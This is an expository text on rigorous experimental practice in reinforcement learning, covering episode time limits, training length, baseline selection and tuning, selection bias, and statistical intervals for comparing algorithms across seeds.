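The time limit in the last row is easy to overlook. An agent that survives indefinitely and scores at a steady rate can collect about six times as many points in thirty minutes as in five. The choice of limit hardly matters for a weak agent that dies within a minute, so it can change the apparent gap between a strong method and a weak one.

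### When time runs out

Time limits matter as much outside Atari. In early implementations of Mountain Car, an episode lasted until the car got out of the valley, and an agent using tile coding typically needed a few thousand steps to do so the first time. Gym's time limit resets the agent long before then.

Patterson and colleagues tested the effect of the limit by running EQRC, an algorithm that uses a neural network, with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. With shorter limits, the algorithm scored much better on average and varied much less from run to run. This is partly because each step subtracts one point, so no episode can score below −200 under the shortest limit. Suppose nine of ten agents escape in 150 steps and the tenth never does. Under a limit of 200, the tenth agent scores only 50 points below the others, and the average is −155. Under a limit of 10,000, the average is −1,135.

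A short step limit also makes learning easier, because it resets an agent that has got stuck. Patterson and colleagues compare this to picking up a robot stuck in a corner, and recommend limits of at least 10,000 steps for Mountain Car. A researcher who needs to compare with scores from the Gym version can still use 200, provided every method has the same limit and the paper states it.

The algorithm also has to tell such a truncation from a true termination. For a reward $r$, next state $s'$ and estimated value $\hat v$, the target it learns from should be

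$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task really ended,} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.} \end{cases}$$

A common mistake is to use the first line, which leaves out the value of the next state, when an episode reaches a time limit. If the limit interrupts a car in the valley that is still 100 steps from escaping, the correct target without discounting is $-1 + (-99) = -100$. The mistaken target is $-1$, the same as for a car one step from the goal, so the agent overestimates the value of that part of the valley. Patterson and colleagues advise either discarding the interrupted step or using the second line, which includes the next state's value.

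Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much the correction can matter by training PPO on Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps. With the correct target at the time limit, the agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. In Half Cheetah the mistake affects every episode, because the runner cannot fail and episodes end only at the default limit of 1,000 steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant improvements from the correction, particularly in Half Cheetah and Ant, and noted that papers often leave this detail out. Patterson and colleagues suspect that a wrapper with a similar fault put the older algorithm at a disadvantage in the original Soft Actor-Critic comparison.

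Sometimes the time limit is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues give a small example in which the agent can wait and earn nothing, or jump and earn one point, after which it loses a point on every further step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn this, so they add the remaining time to its observations. On Hopper, an agent with this input learned to throw itself forward at the end of the episode to gain distance, which they call a "photo finish".

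That agent would fall over if the episode continued. A higher score on the time-limited task can thus come with a worse policy for continued hopping, so a fair comparison has to state which of the two tasks the agents are learning. The clock also helped later in training. Across 19 MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds each, PPO without a clock often matched PPO with one at first, then levelled off. Better agents reach the time limit more often, so they more often encounter endings they can't predict without a clock. Careless handling of time limits can therefore hold back a strong baseline more than a weak one.

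### How long to train

Researchers usually train Atari agents for either 200 million frames, about 38 days of play, or 400,000 frames, less than two hours. They call the shorter version, which tests fast learning, Atari 100k because a frame skip of 4 gives the agent 100,000 decisions. Castro also lists papers that used 4, 40 and 100 million frames, and thinks most such choices are somewhat arbitrary and come from limited computing budgets.

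*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports scores at four points in training, so readers can see how training length affects the rankings. It ran DQN five times and Sarsa(λ) with its hand-designed screen features 24 times per game, under identical settings. These are the average scores on three of the five games used for tuning.

| Game and algorithm | 10 million frames | 50 million | 200 million |
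|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, Sarsa(λ) | 1,149 | 1,851 | 2,232 |
| Beam Rider, DQN | 694 | 4,552 | 5,701 |
| Seaquest, Sarsa(λ) | 748 | 1,204 | 1,403 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 312 | 1,431 | 1,486 |
| Asterix, Sarsa(λ) | 2,088 | 3,411 | 4,395 |
| Asterix, DQN | 1,733 | 3,123 | 2,867 |

At 10 million frames, Sarsa(λ) leads on all five tuning games, but at 200 million DQN leads on all but Asterix. Across all 60 games, DQN leads on fewer than 20% at 10 million frames and is about level with Sarsa(λ) at 100 million. This makes sense, since DQN has to learn from scratch how to interpret the screen, while Sarsa(λ) starts with features that people designed. Both rankings are valid because they measure different things: how quickly a method learns and how well it eventually performs.

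More training does not always raise the score. On Centipede, Sarsa(λ) averaged 15,599 points at 100 million frames and 1,189 at 200 million. A paper that stopped at 100 million frames would have reported a high score and missed the later collapse. So would a paper that followed the DQN team's practice of testing the best policy found at any time during training. Two papers with the same training length can still disagree if one reports the best policy and the other reports the average of the last 100 training episodes, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends.

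Comparing a new method on Atari 100k with an older one by reading the older one's learning curve at 400,000 frames is usually unfair to the older method, because its settings were chosen for a longer run. In the 200-million-frame DQN experiments, the share of random moves falls from 100% to 1% over the first million frames, so at 400,000 frames the agent still makes about 60% of its moves at random. Castro recalls that this kind of mismatch misled people when the paper that introduced Atari 100k reported that its method, SimPLe, beat Rainbow. Another group later showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger at that length.

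Patterson and colleagues say it is unclear what a win on Atari 100k means. The benchmark may favour agents that learn aggressively, for instance with large step sizes, and would become unstable in a longer run. One way to check is to keep training past the short limit. BBF's developers did this after their agent passed the human score on Atari 100k, to make sure it kept improving.

Patterson and colleagues also advise choosing the training length to suit the question rather than copying it from earlier papers. A researcher can usually do this and still match the earlier work by training for as long as the question requires and also reporting the score at the earlier paper's length. For the altered Expected Sarsa, a short run is enough to test a claim that it finds the goal sooner, but testing a claim about its final route requires a run long enough for the learning curve to flatten.

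### When to copy a number and when to rerun

McLean and colleagues conclude from the confusion over Meta-World that researchers should run their own baselines instead of copying numbers from earlier papers. Patterson and colleagues are slightly more permissive. They accept reused code or data if the researcher trusts the implementation, knows that its performance is representative of the baseline, and is either making a simple change to that code or comparing complete systems. The last condition rules out the common practice of writing a new method from scratch, copying the baseline's score and attributing the whole difference to one idea. The difference may come from any of the dozens of other choices in the two programs.

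The main argument for copying published results is that rerunning baselines takes a lot of compute. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* gives this as one reason why authors compare Atari results from different protocols. Running 60 games at 200 million frames each does take a lot of compute, but other benchmarks often need less than people assume. A run on MT10 took McLean and colleagues about six hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor. If every seed takes that long, three baselines with ten seeds each need 180 hours, or about a week on one machine. That is a modest amount of compute for finding out that a 16.9-point lead does not exist.

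A workable rule is to copy a published number only when the environment version, settings, time limit and its handling, training length and score calculation all match the new experiment. The number should also come from people who had reason to tune the baseline well, and the new method should differ from that baseline only in the part under study, unless the claim is about whole systems. If these conditions appear to hold, the researcher can check by rerunning the baseline in one environment. If the result is close to the published one, given how much runs vary, copying the rest is reasonable. Otherwise, the researcher has to rerun the baseline in every environment.

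The check will sometimes fail for reasons nobody can trace, as with PCGrad's score of 90. The researcher should then compare the new method with the rerun, since the two share the same conditions, and report the published figure beside it with a note on the discrepancy. A setting that appears in neither the older paper nor its code counts as a mismatch.

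## Choosing and tuning the baselines

A researcher who reruns the baselines must choose the algorithms and their hyperparameters. A poor choice of either can make a useless change look like an improvement. Readers will rarely notice, because a good algorithm with bad settings produces the same kind of learning curve as a bad algorithm.

### Which baselines a claim needs

If the claim is that one change to Expected Sarsa gets the agent to the goal sooner, the most important baseline is Expected Sarsa without the change, run in the same code and tuned as much. Patterson and colleagues give a similar example with the replay buffer, which stores the past steps DQN learns from. A researcher could add a new kind of buffer to both DQN and another algorithm, A3C, and compare each with its original version. It doesn't matter how DQN with the new buffer compares with the original A3C, because those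 two differ in many other ways.

An ablated agent also needs retuning before its score can be meaningfully compared with the complete agent's. The original hyperparameters suited the agent with every component in place, so a lower score after removing one may only mean that the remaining agent needs different hyperparameters.

A comparison should include the best existing method with a similar design and the same purpose. Beating the unchanged version doesn't show that a change is worth adopting, since another method may already fix the same problem. For the altered Expected Sarsa in Mountain Car, the comparison should include Sarsa(λ).

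Calibration baselines help readers interpret scores. A member of Patterson's group once submitted a paper comparing an agent for the card game hearts with human players and the best search program. A reviewer complained that there was no random player. Adding one proved useful because it showed that the agent and all the other baselines were strong. In the maze, an agent that moves at random would mark the bottom of the scale, and the 15-step route marks the top, at 0.86. An improvement from 0.80 to 0.82 is small in absolute terms, but it is a third of the 0.06 that was left to gain.

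A much simpler learner is another useful reference. If Sarsa(λ) with overlapping grids does as well as a neural network, a neural network isn't necessary for that environment. An oracle, which has information or computing time that the new method lacks, is also useful. For example, researchers who estimate values with a weighted sum of features often compare their methods with least-squares temporal-difference learning. Its computation per step grows with the square of the number of weights, so with 1,000 weights it needs on the order of a million operations where the usual methods need a thousand. A method that comes close to it with much less computation is using its experience efficiently.

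Human scores on Atari games are a weaker reference than they appear, because a human player is slowed by having to see the screen, react and move a physical joystick, and the agent is not. Patterson and colleagues still consider human-level play informative, but they doubt that the comparison means much once an agent exceeds the human score by orders of magnitude.

### A few close baselines or a long leaderboard

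Adding more algorithms makes an experiment harder to interpret and increases the computation it needs. If a new policy-gradient method, which adjusts its policy directly, beats a method that learns a model of the environment, the result reveals little about the new idea, because the two programs share almost nothing. Each extra algorithm also needs its own tuning and runs, and it adds comparisons in which a difference could arise by chance. Six algorithms form 15 pairs. The Bonferroni correction, the standard adjustment for several comparisons, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons, so five comparisons with an overall error rate of 5% allow only 1% each. Meeting this stricter standard takes more runs.

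An author who picks only a few baselines can pick weak ones. Authors can reduce that risk by naming the strongest closely related algorithm as a baseline before running any experiments, and a reviewer who knows the area can check one or two choices more easily than twelve. The wide comparison that an engineer needs belongs in a separate study with enough resources to tune every algorithm.

### Designer bias

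Designer bias builds up long before the final experiment, as inventors spend months adjusting their method and dropping the environments that don't suit it. Patterson and colleagues illustrate it with Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. A researcher invents DeepQ, an algorithm that learns action values with a neural network, and compares it with a downloaded DQN program, using default hyperparameters that somebody chose for a different environment. DQN fails, and DeepQ appears far better. After a little retuning, DQN performs very well, so the first comparison mostly measured how badly the defaults suited Lunar Lander.

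A paper that offers to fix a failure has to show that the new method avoids the failure, which takes only one working setting, and that the baseline fails, which requires ruling out every reasonable setting. Suppose a researcher adds momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, to temporal-difference learning, and the estimates diverge on Baird's counterexample with the usual momentum value of 0.9. Running a hundred more seeds at 0.9 would not show whether they also diverge at 0.1 or 0.99. Patterson and colleagues conclude that momentum probably doesn't cure the divergence, but stress that the evidence covers only the values somebody has tried. In a fair experiment of this kind, most of the tuning effort goes into the baseline, whereas inventors naturally put most of it into their own method.

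New hyperparameters cause a related problem. Suppose a researcher changes DQN so that it adapts how often it refreshes its target network, and the adaptation rule has a setting of its own. If the researcher keeps DQN's old settings and tunes only the new one, the modified version will probably win because it had one more number to optimise. Patterson and colleagues point to a 2018 study of generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, which found that many newer designs improved little or not at all on a sensibly tuned older one.

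Researchers can counter some of this bias by putting their own method at a disadvantage, for instance by giving it a smaller network than the baselines. If it still performs better, the gain would probably be at least as large in a fair comparison, though nobody can tell how much larger.

### How Rainbow lost to SimPLe and then beat it

The best-known case of an untuned baseline is from the Atari 100k benchmark. When SimPLe beat Rainbow there, Rainbow was still using settings from runs 500 times as long (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024, *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*).

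In 2019 van Hasselt and colleagues responded with Data Efficient Rainbow, the same algorithm with hyperparameters chosen for the short benchmark, and it beat SimPLe. Among other changes, the retuned version updates its network at every decision, whereas Rainbow updates once every four, which allows at most 25,000 updates in a run of 100,000 decisions. The retuned version also counts ten steps of actual reward before using its own estimate of the rest, while Rainbow counts three.

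Retuning Rainbow reversed its ranking against SimPLe, but didn't show that SimPLe's approach was bad, since more tuning might have improved SimPLe too. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's original settings were too specialised for the long benchmark and the new ones for the short benchmark. A researcher who takes either version to a new problem should expect to tune it again.

### A tuning procedure and its cost

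Patterson and colleagues recommend a two-stage procedure as a reasonable start. For two algorithms in one environment, it works like this:

1. Fix the performance measure before tuning, for example the average height of the learning curve.
2. Give each algorithm the same number of settings. Suppose one has a single hyperparameter and the other has two. The first could try the six values $2^{-6}, 2^{-5}, \dots, 2^{-1}$. The second could combine three values of one hyperparameter ($2^{-5}$, $2^{-3}$ and $2^{-2}$) with two of the other (0.1 and 0.5), which also makes six.
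3. Make the ranges wide. If the best value lies at the end of a range, a better one may lie outside it, so extend the range and give the other algorithm as many extra settings. If the score changes sharply between neighbouring values, test more values there.
4. Run every setting with several seeds, say ten, and pick the setting with the best average.
5. Run each algorithm's chosen setting again with thirty new seeds, and report only these runs.

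The cost per environment is

$$\underbrace{2 \times 6 \times 10}_{\text{tuning}} + \underbrace{2 \times 30}_{\text{fresh runs}} = 180 \text{ runs},$$

and each further algorithm adds 90. In a small maze, 180 runs are cheap. On Atari they are not. Obando-Ceron and colleagues needed two to four hours for an Atari 100k run on one Tesla P100 processor, and one to two days for a run of 40 million frames. At those speeds, 180 runs on a single game would keep one processor busy for 15 to 30 days at the short length and for six months to a year at the longer one.

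Testing the same number of hyperparameter settings for each algorithm doesn't guarantee a fair search. Six values cover one hyperparameter well, but a three-by-two grid covers two thinly, so the algorithm with more to tune is likely to end up further from its best performance. This is partly a real drawback of using that algorithm. Patterson and colleagues admit that no precise recipe makes such a comparison perfectly fair.

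Grid search also quickly becomes impractical. Three values for each of seven hyperparameters make $3^7 = 2{,}187$ settings, before any repeated runs. Automatic search tools avoid this by trying only some combinations, chosen at random or based on earlier results. When using these tools, researchers can keep the comparison fair by giving each algorithm the same number of trials, steps and seeds.

The two-stage procedure also has weaknesses, since it discards the tuning runs and its final confidence interval describes only the chosen setting. If ten noisy runs led the researcher to pick the wrong setting, thirty fresh runs will measure that setting precisely but understate what the algorithm could do. Patterson and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less compute because it reuses the tuning runs. It draws ten runs at random, with replacement, from each setting's ten, averages them,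 records the best average, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recorded averages reflects the uncertainty in tuning. In that form, the method still overestimates performance, because the average of the recorded maxima can't be lower than the best average in the original data. Fresh runs avoid this bias, so they are a safer check on the final score.

### Why the winning score is too high

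The best of several noisy averages tends to be too high. If $\bar G_h$ is the average score of setting $h$ over its runs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_h \bar G_h\Big] \ \ge\ \max_h \mathbb{E}\big[\bar G_h\big].$$

Suppose six settings are equally good, and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ from run to run. The best of the six averages will exceed the true average by about 0.4σ on average with ten runs per setting, and by about 0.73σ with three. With a hundred equally good settings and ten runs each, the overestimate is about 0.79σ, so a researcher can raise an algorithm's tuned score just by trying more settings. When Patterson and colleagues simulated 1,000 tuning experiments with DQN on Mountain Car, about 96% overstated the average performance of the best setting.

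Selection bias matters more as searches get larger. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite parts of SAC, PPO and DQN, and kept the versions that scored best. In a typical search, they tested about 230 candidate programs in short runs with one seed each, gave about 18 of them longer runs with two seeds, then trained the best five at full length with three seeds and selected the highest scorer.

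Li and colleagues retrained the champions for nine tasks with PPO and DQN. On seven of the nine, the new scores were lower than the winning selection scores, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale that adjusts for each task's range of returns. A drop of 0.071 can matter, since the champion's whole gain over PPO on the walking task Walker2d is about 0.07 on the same scale. Li and colleagues rightly report the new scores, but they list the same three seed numbers for selection and re-evaluation on every task except Mountain Car. New seeds might have revealed larger drops.

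On Mountain Car, the champion scored −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten. Selection bias can't explain the change, because the score went up. Eight of the ten runs learned to escape in about 130 steps, and the other two failed and scored −200 under the usual 200-step limit. At that success rate, three runs include two or more failures about 10% of the time, as seems to have happened here. About half the time they include none, which would give an average of about −131. A search that judges hundreds of programs on a few runs each will favour programs whose runs happened not to fail.

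The unmodified DQN scored −200 on all ten seeds, as an agent moving at random almost certainly would. Li and colleagues say they carried over their budgets and hyperparameters from SAC without adjusting them for DQN or PPO. The champion did succeed, but beating a baseline that never escaped the valley is little evidence of whether it improves on a well-tuned DQN.

### How much the settings matter

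In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied 8 hyperparameters of DQN, 7 of SAC and 11 of PPO, one at a time. They ran five seeds per value in environments ranging from simple control problems to simulated robots. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 combinations of algorithm, environment and hyperparameter. Researchers seldom tune PPO's clip range, which limits how far one update can move the policy, but even this setting could determine whether the agent learned to control a simulated four-legged robot.

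One or two hyperparameters usually accounted for most of the effect on scores, but they differed between environments. For PPO, the most important was the learning rate in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed arm, and the clip range in Pendulum. A researcher who always tunes the same two hyperparameters will therefore sometimes miss the important one. Scores mostly changed smoothly between neighbouring values, and the hyperparameters hardly interacted on the two tasks where Eimer and colleagues checked for interactions. Both properties make tuning easier, and Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning as many hyperparameters as possible.

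Random seeds were a bigger obstacle. The table gives results for PPO on Acrobot, where the agent loses a point per step, so each number is roughly how many steps the agent needed, and lower is better. Random search tries settings at random, and DEHB tests many settings in short runs and continues only with the promising ones.

| Search tool | Seeds used for tuning | Score on tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
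|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 3 | 76 | 381 |

A researcher who reported the new method on its tuning seeds and a baseline on fresh ones could thus show a very large gain where none exists. Tuning on three seeds instead of one helped random search but not DEHB. DEHB found the best settings for the tuning seeds, but those settings transferred worst to new seeds, so separate test seeds are more necessary with a stronger search tool.

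DEHB did better on harder tasks. Eimer and colleagues compared it with hand-tuned settings on six of them, three with simulated robots and three video games. With a budget of 16 full training runs, its average rank was slightly better than that of the hand-tuned settings, and with 64 it was better still. The original tuning for the video games had used 810 runs. Published settings are therefore not always hard to beat. If a researcher applies a modern search tool only to the new method and copies the baseline's settings from its paper, the tool may account for the whole improvement.

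Obando-Ceron and colleagues asked whether good settings carry over from one situation to another. They varied 12 hyperparameters of Data Efficient Rainbow and of a DQN variant called DrQ(ε) on the 26 games of Atari 100k, with five seeds each, at both the short length and 40 million frames. This took about 108,000 runs. For each hyperparameter, they ranked its values from best to worst in every condition and measured how far the ranks moved. If a hyperparameter has $m$ values and value $i$ has rank $r_{ij}$ in condition $j$, their score is

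$$\mathrm{THC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\max_j r_{ij}-\min_j r_{ij}}{m-1}.$$

A score of 0 means the ranking never changed. A high score means the hyperparameter probably needs retuning. Values whose results overlap share an averaged rank, so small differences count for less.

Good settings for one agent mostly worked for the other, though some differences were strong, but good settings for short training mostly did not carry over to long training. The number of decisions between updates mattered most there, along with a small constant in the Adam optimiser that is only meant to prevent division by numbers close to zero. Settings transferred worst between games. For example, the ranking of batch sizes (the number of past steps in each update) on Kangaroo was close to the reverse of the ranking on Gopher.

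All the scores between agents were below 0.5, but scores cannot go very high when only two conditions are compared. If a hyperparameter has three values and their order reverses completely, the ranks move by 2, 0 and 2, and the score is only $(1+0+1)/3$, or about 0.67. Both agents are also based on Q-learning, so the result may not extend to an algorithm like PPO. Scores between games tend to be higher partly because they take the widest gap over many games instead of two agents. The reversed rankings for batch size are better evidence that games differ than these higher scores are.

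These findings complicate the advice to tune on a few environments and test on others. Obando-Ceron and colleagues doubt that three to five tuning games are enough, because settings chosen on those games may work poorly in the rest. The split still gives a fair estimate of how an algorithm performs in games it wasn't tuned on, provided every algorithm goes through the same procedure. It doesn't show how well the algorithm could perform with settings tuned for each game, and a paper should state which of the two it reports.

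Castro, who co-wrote the 108,000-run study, writes that an algorithm's performance often depends mostly on its hyperparameter settings. Recent algorithms also require a lot of tuning. Patterson and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Adkins, Bowling and White, note that these algorithms have dozens of hyperparameters, not counting those of the neural network.

### Default settings and released code

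Researchers who run a baseline from released code with its default settings usually argue that this takes little compute and favours no one. They have a point, since an engineer cooling a data centre can't try many settings on the real system and so may have to run the algorithm with its defaults. Released code is also often better than a rival's rewrite. Li and colleagues began one set of searches from their own SAC program and another from two open-source versions, with the same network size and hyperparameters. The table shows average returns on four of the nine tasks they tried both ways.

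| Task | Own code | Own code after search | Open-source code | Open-source code after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Cheetah Run | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,430 | 4,672 | 4,690 |
| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |

On Half Cheetah, the search improved the researchers' own code by 78%, but the result still scored well below unmodified open-source code. The same was true on three more of the nine tasks. Across all nine, the average gain was 35.0% when the search started from the researchers' code and 9.2% when it started from the stronger open-source code. Six of the nine gains over the open-source code were smaller than the combined variation between seeds. Li and colleagues deserve credit for running both comparisons, since the first alone would have looked far more impressive.

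In the Lunar Lander example, default settings made a good algorithm fail. Developers usually choose defaults using a small set of simulated environments. Eimer and colleagues add that software libraries seldom document how their recommended settings were chosen, and that these settings typically don't transfer well to other environments or algorithms. Giving every algorithm its defaults therefore favours whichever one has defaults that happen to suit the environment.

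Patterson and colleagues accept default hyperparameters in studies that compare complete systems to find which program a practitioner should download. Such a study can't support a claim about the ideas behind the programs. For a claim about one idea, their conditions for reusing code also apply to the code's hyperparameters. The downloaded DQN in Lunar Lander doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody had checked that its score there was typical of DQN.

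Patterson and colleagues also have doubts about tuning separately for each environment, although they explain how to do it. They generally advise against reporting only the score at the best setting found for each environment, because a user may never achieve that score. One alternative is to plot each algorithm's scores for all the settings tested, to show whether good results are common or rare. The range of values tested then matters a great deal, because a researcher can make a rival algorithm look fragile by including absurd ones.

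Eimer and colleagues would accept reused hyperparameters if the researcher reports where they came from and how they were tuned, the tuning had the same budget and range of values as for the other methods, and the test seeds differ from the tuning seeds. If that information is missing, they prefer retuning.

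## How many runs to do and how to state the uncertainty

The tuning procedure described above ends with thirty new runs of each algorithm, but many influential papers report five or fewer. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed that five can be badly misleading. They trained TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on Half Cheetah, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, one clearly better than the other. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter of the runs behind them, gave a p-value of 0.0016 averaged over all of training. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two algorithms are the same.

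One split shows that such a result can occur, but not how often. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and a test with an error rate of 5% should find a difference in about six of them. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often this happens. They took 42 runs of DDPG on Half Cheetah, drew two random groups from them, tested for a difference, and repeated this many times for each group size. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different scatter, found a difference somewhat more than 5% of the time. A test based on the bootstrap, explained below, found one about 10% of the time. In another example, Colas and colleagues compared five runs of a DDPG program with five other runs of the same program and got a p-value of 0.031.

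A one-in-ten chance of a false alarm is a modest risk for a researcher who makes a single planned comparison, but it grows quickly when researchers choose among runs. A lucky run is also a poor guide to how the algorithm will perform when someone trains it again. Henderson and colleagues found papers that averaged only the best few of several runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), by some of the same researchers, notes that several known codebases included a routine for finding the best seed.

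Repeating one seed doesn't help either, because identical runs contain no more information about the algorithm than one of them. The experiments in *GzDRL* (2026) used a version of the Gazebo robot simulator that repeats exactly. On a hovering task, five PPO runs with the same seed had the same learning curve, while the curves from five runs with different seeds spread widely.

### Four ways to state the spread

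Suppose an algorithm scores $M_1, \dots, M_n$ in $n$ runs, with average $\bar M$. The standard deviation

$$\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(M_i-\bar M)^2}$$

describes how much individual runs differ. More runs make it a better estimate, but do not shrink it towards zero, because the agents really do differ.

The standard error, $\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, describes how far the average of $n$ runs is likely to be from the average of infinitely many. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

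A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If scores follow roughly a bell curve, the 95% interval is

$$\bar M \pm t_n\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where the multiplier $t_n$ comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the fact that $\hat\sigma$ is itself an estimate. It is 4.303 for three runs, 2.776 for five, 2.262 for ten and 1.962 for a thousand. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average.

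Many papers shade one standard error on either side of the learning curve, and readers can easily mistake this band for a 95% confidence interval. Based on the t-distribution, it is only a 63% interval with five runs and a 66% interval with ten, not the 50% that Patterson and colleagues report for ten runs. They advise against reporting standard errors at all, since a researcher might as well choose a confidence level and use it.

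A tolerance interval, by contrast, estimates the range in which most agents' performance falls. A typical one covers at least 90% of the agents an algorithm produces, with 95% confidence. Like the standard deviation, it does not shrink to zero as runs are added. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, even the full range from the worst run to the best meets this standard only with 46 or more runs.

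Whether to report a tolerance interval or a confidence interval depends on the claim. An engineer who will train one agent and use it needs to know how bad that agent might be, so the tolerance interval is more useful. A researcher who claims that one algorithm is better on average needs a confidence interval. An average can also differ from the typical result. When Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, the average final return was about −425, but the most common result was about −450 and a smaller group of agents reached about −250.

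### The bootstrap

The t interval relies on a bell curve, which scores like those DQN returns do not follow. The percentile bootstrap avoids that assumption by treating the observed runs as a stand-in for all possible runs:

1. Take the $n$ scores from the experiment.
2. Draw $n$ scores from them at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Compute the average of the drawn scores.
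4. Repeat the last two steps many times, say 10,000.
5. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these averages as the 95% interval.

The same steps work for a median or any other statistic. But the procedure can only resample the observed results, so with a handful of runs, the resampled averages vary too little and the interval is too narrow.

Researchers disagree about when to use the bootstrap. Patterson and colleagues recommend it as the default, with the t interval for scores that look bell-shaped. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test and would not use the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. In their DDPG data, the bootstrap gave about twice as many false positives as it should have, even with ten runs. The disagreement matters little for large experiments, but for small ones Colas and colleagues have the better evidence because they measured the false positive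 rate.

### Comparing two algorithms under the same seeds

A researcher who wants to know whether one algorithm beats another should compute an interval for the difference. In an invented example, algorithms A and B each run once on each of the same five seeds.

| Seed | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| 3 | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| 4 | 130 | 121 | 9 |
| 5 | 110 | 101 | 9 |
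| Average | 110 | 103 | 7 |

A's standard deviation is 15.8, so its 95% interval is $110 \pm 2.776 \times 15.8/\sqrt5$, or about 90 to 130. B's is about 87 to 119. The intervals mostly overlap, so a reader of the usual plot would conclude that the experiment found no difference between A and B.

But A won under every seed. The five differences have a standard deviation of only 3.4, which gives an interval of $7 \pm 2.776 \times 3.4/\sqrt5$, or about 2.8 to 11.2. This interval excludes zero, so the data do favour A. If the researcher treats the ten scores as unpaired, the interval for the difference runs from about −14 to 28.

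The gain comes from the correlation between the two columns. The variance of a difference is

$$\sigma_{A-B}^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B,$$

where ρ is the correlation between A's and B's scores under the same seed. In the table ρ is about 0.99, far higher than most real experiments would give, and the last term cancels nearly all of the first two. If ρ were zero, pairing would do slight harm. The paired interval would run from about −18 to 32, wider than the unpaired one, because five differences give a less reliable estimate of the scatter than ten separate scores. Pairing therefore helps only where the shared seeds make the scores rise and fall together.

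With only the five differences in the table to resample, the bootstrap gives an interval from 4.0 to 9.4, little more than half as wide as the t interval.

Running two agents with the same seed does not guarantee that their results will be correlated. Patterson and colleagues describe a researcher who adds an extra output to a neural network, to predict the next state, and compares agents with and without it. The larger network needs more random numbers for its starting weights. If the program has only one random-number generator, the two agents then begin their first episode in different places, even with the same seed. With separate generators for the agent and the environment, both agents start in the same place and experience the same chance events until they choose different actions. After that, their experiences diverge and the correlation may fade.

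Pairing can still help in practice. In a comparison of DQN with EQRC on Mountain Car, the separate learning curves were nearly indistinguishable early in training, but a plot of their difference was clearer. Researchers should decide whether to pair before they see the scores, because otherwise they can compute both the paired and unpaired intervals and report whichever excludes zero.

The interval for the difference is also more useful than a p-value, because it shows how large the gain is as well as whether there is one. With enough runs, even a negligible improvement becomes statistically significant. P-values are also easy to misread. Patterson and colleagues cite statistical work in which, under sensible assumptions, a result with a p-value of 0.05 had up to a 26% chance of being wrong, not the 5% a reader might assume.

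### Failures that ten runs can miss

No interval can account for an event that never occurred in the sample. Patterson and colleagues illustrate this with DQN on PuddleWorld, in which the agent crosses a floor to reach a goal and loses points in puddles on the way. About 5% of DQN agents do very badly there. The probability that ten runs include none of them is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

so three experiments in five would overestimate DQN's average performance and at the same time underestimate its variation. In the sample of ten that they show, all the runs did well, and four of the intervals they computed missed the true average, which they had estimated from 250 runs.

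Only the sample Bernstein interval contained the true average. It makes very few assumptions, but it was so wide that it covered most of the possible averages. Detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took up to 1,000 runs with that interval and 30 with the percentile bootstrap.

Patterson and colleagues report that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this example, and 30 for an accurate average. Those numbers are somewhat optimistic as a general rule, because if 5% of runs fail, 30 runs will include no failures 21% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Patterson and colleagues found rare failures like this in nearly every environment where they tried DQN. Some agents on Lunar Lander flew off into space, and some in a cliff-side grid learned to jump over the edge immediately.

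A summary that drops the worst runs, such as the interquartile mean of one environment's scores, would hide these agents. Whether that matters depends on the research question, so a researcher should drop those runs only if doing so suits the question, not to make the interval look better.

### Planning the number of runs

Researchers can also miss a real improvement, and a power analysis estimates beforehand how likely that is. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG on Half Cheetah, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that adds it to the network's weights.

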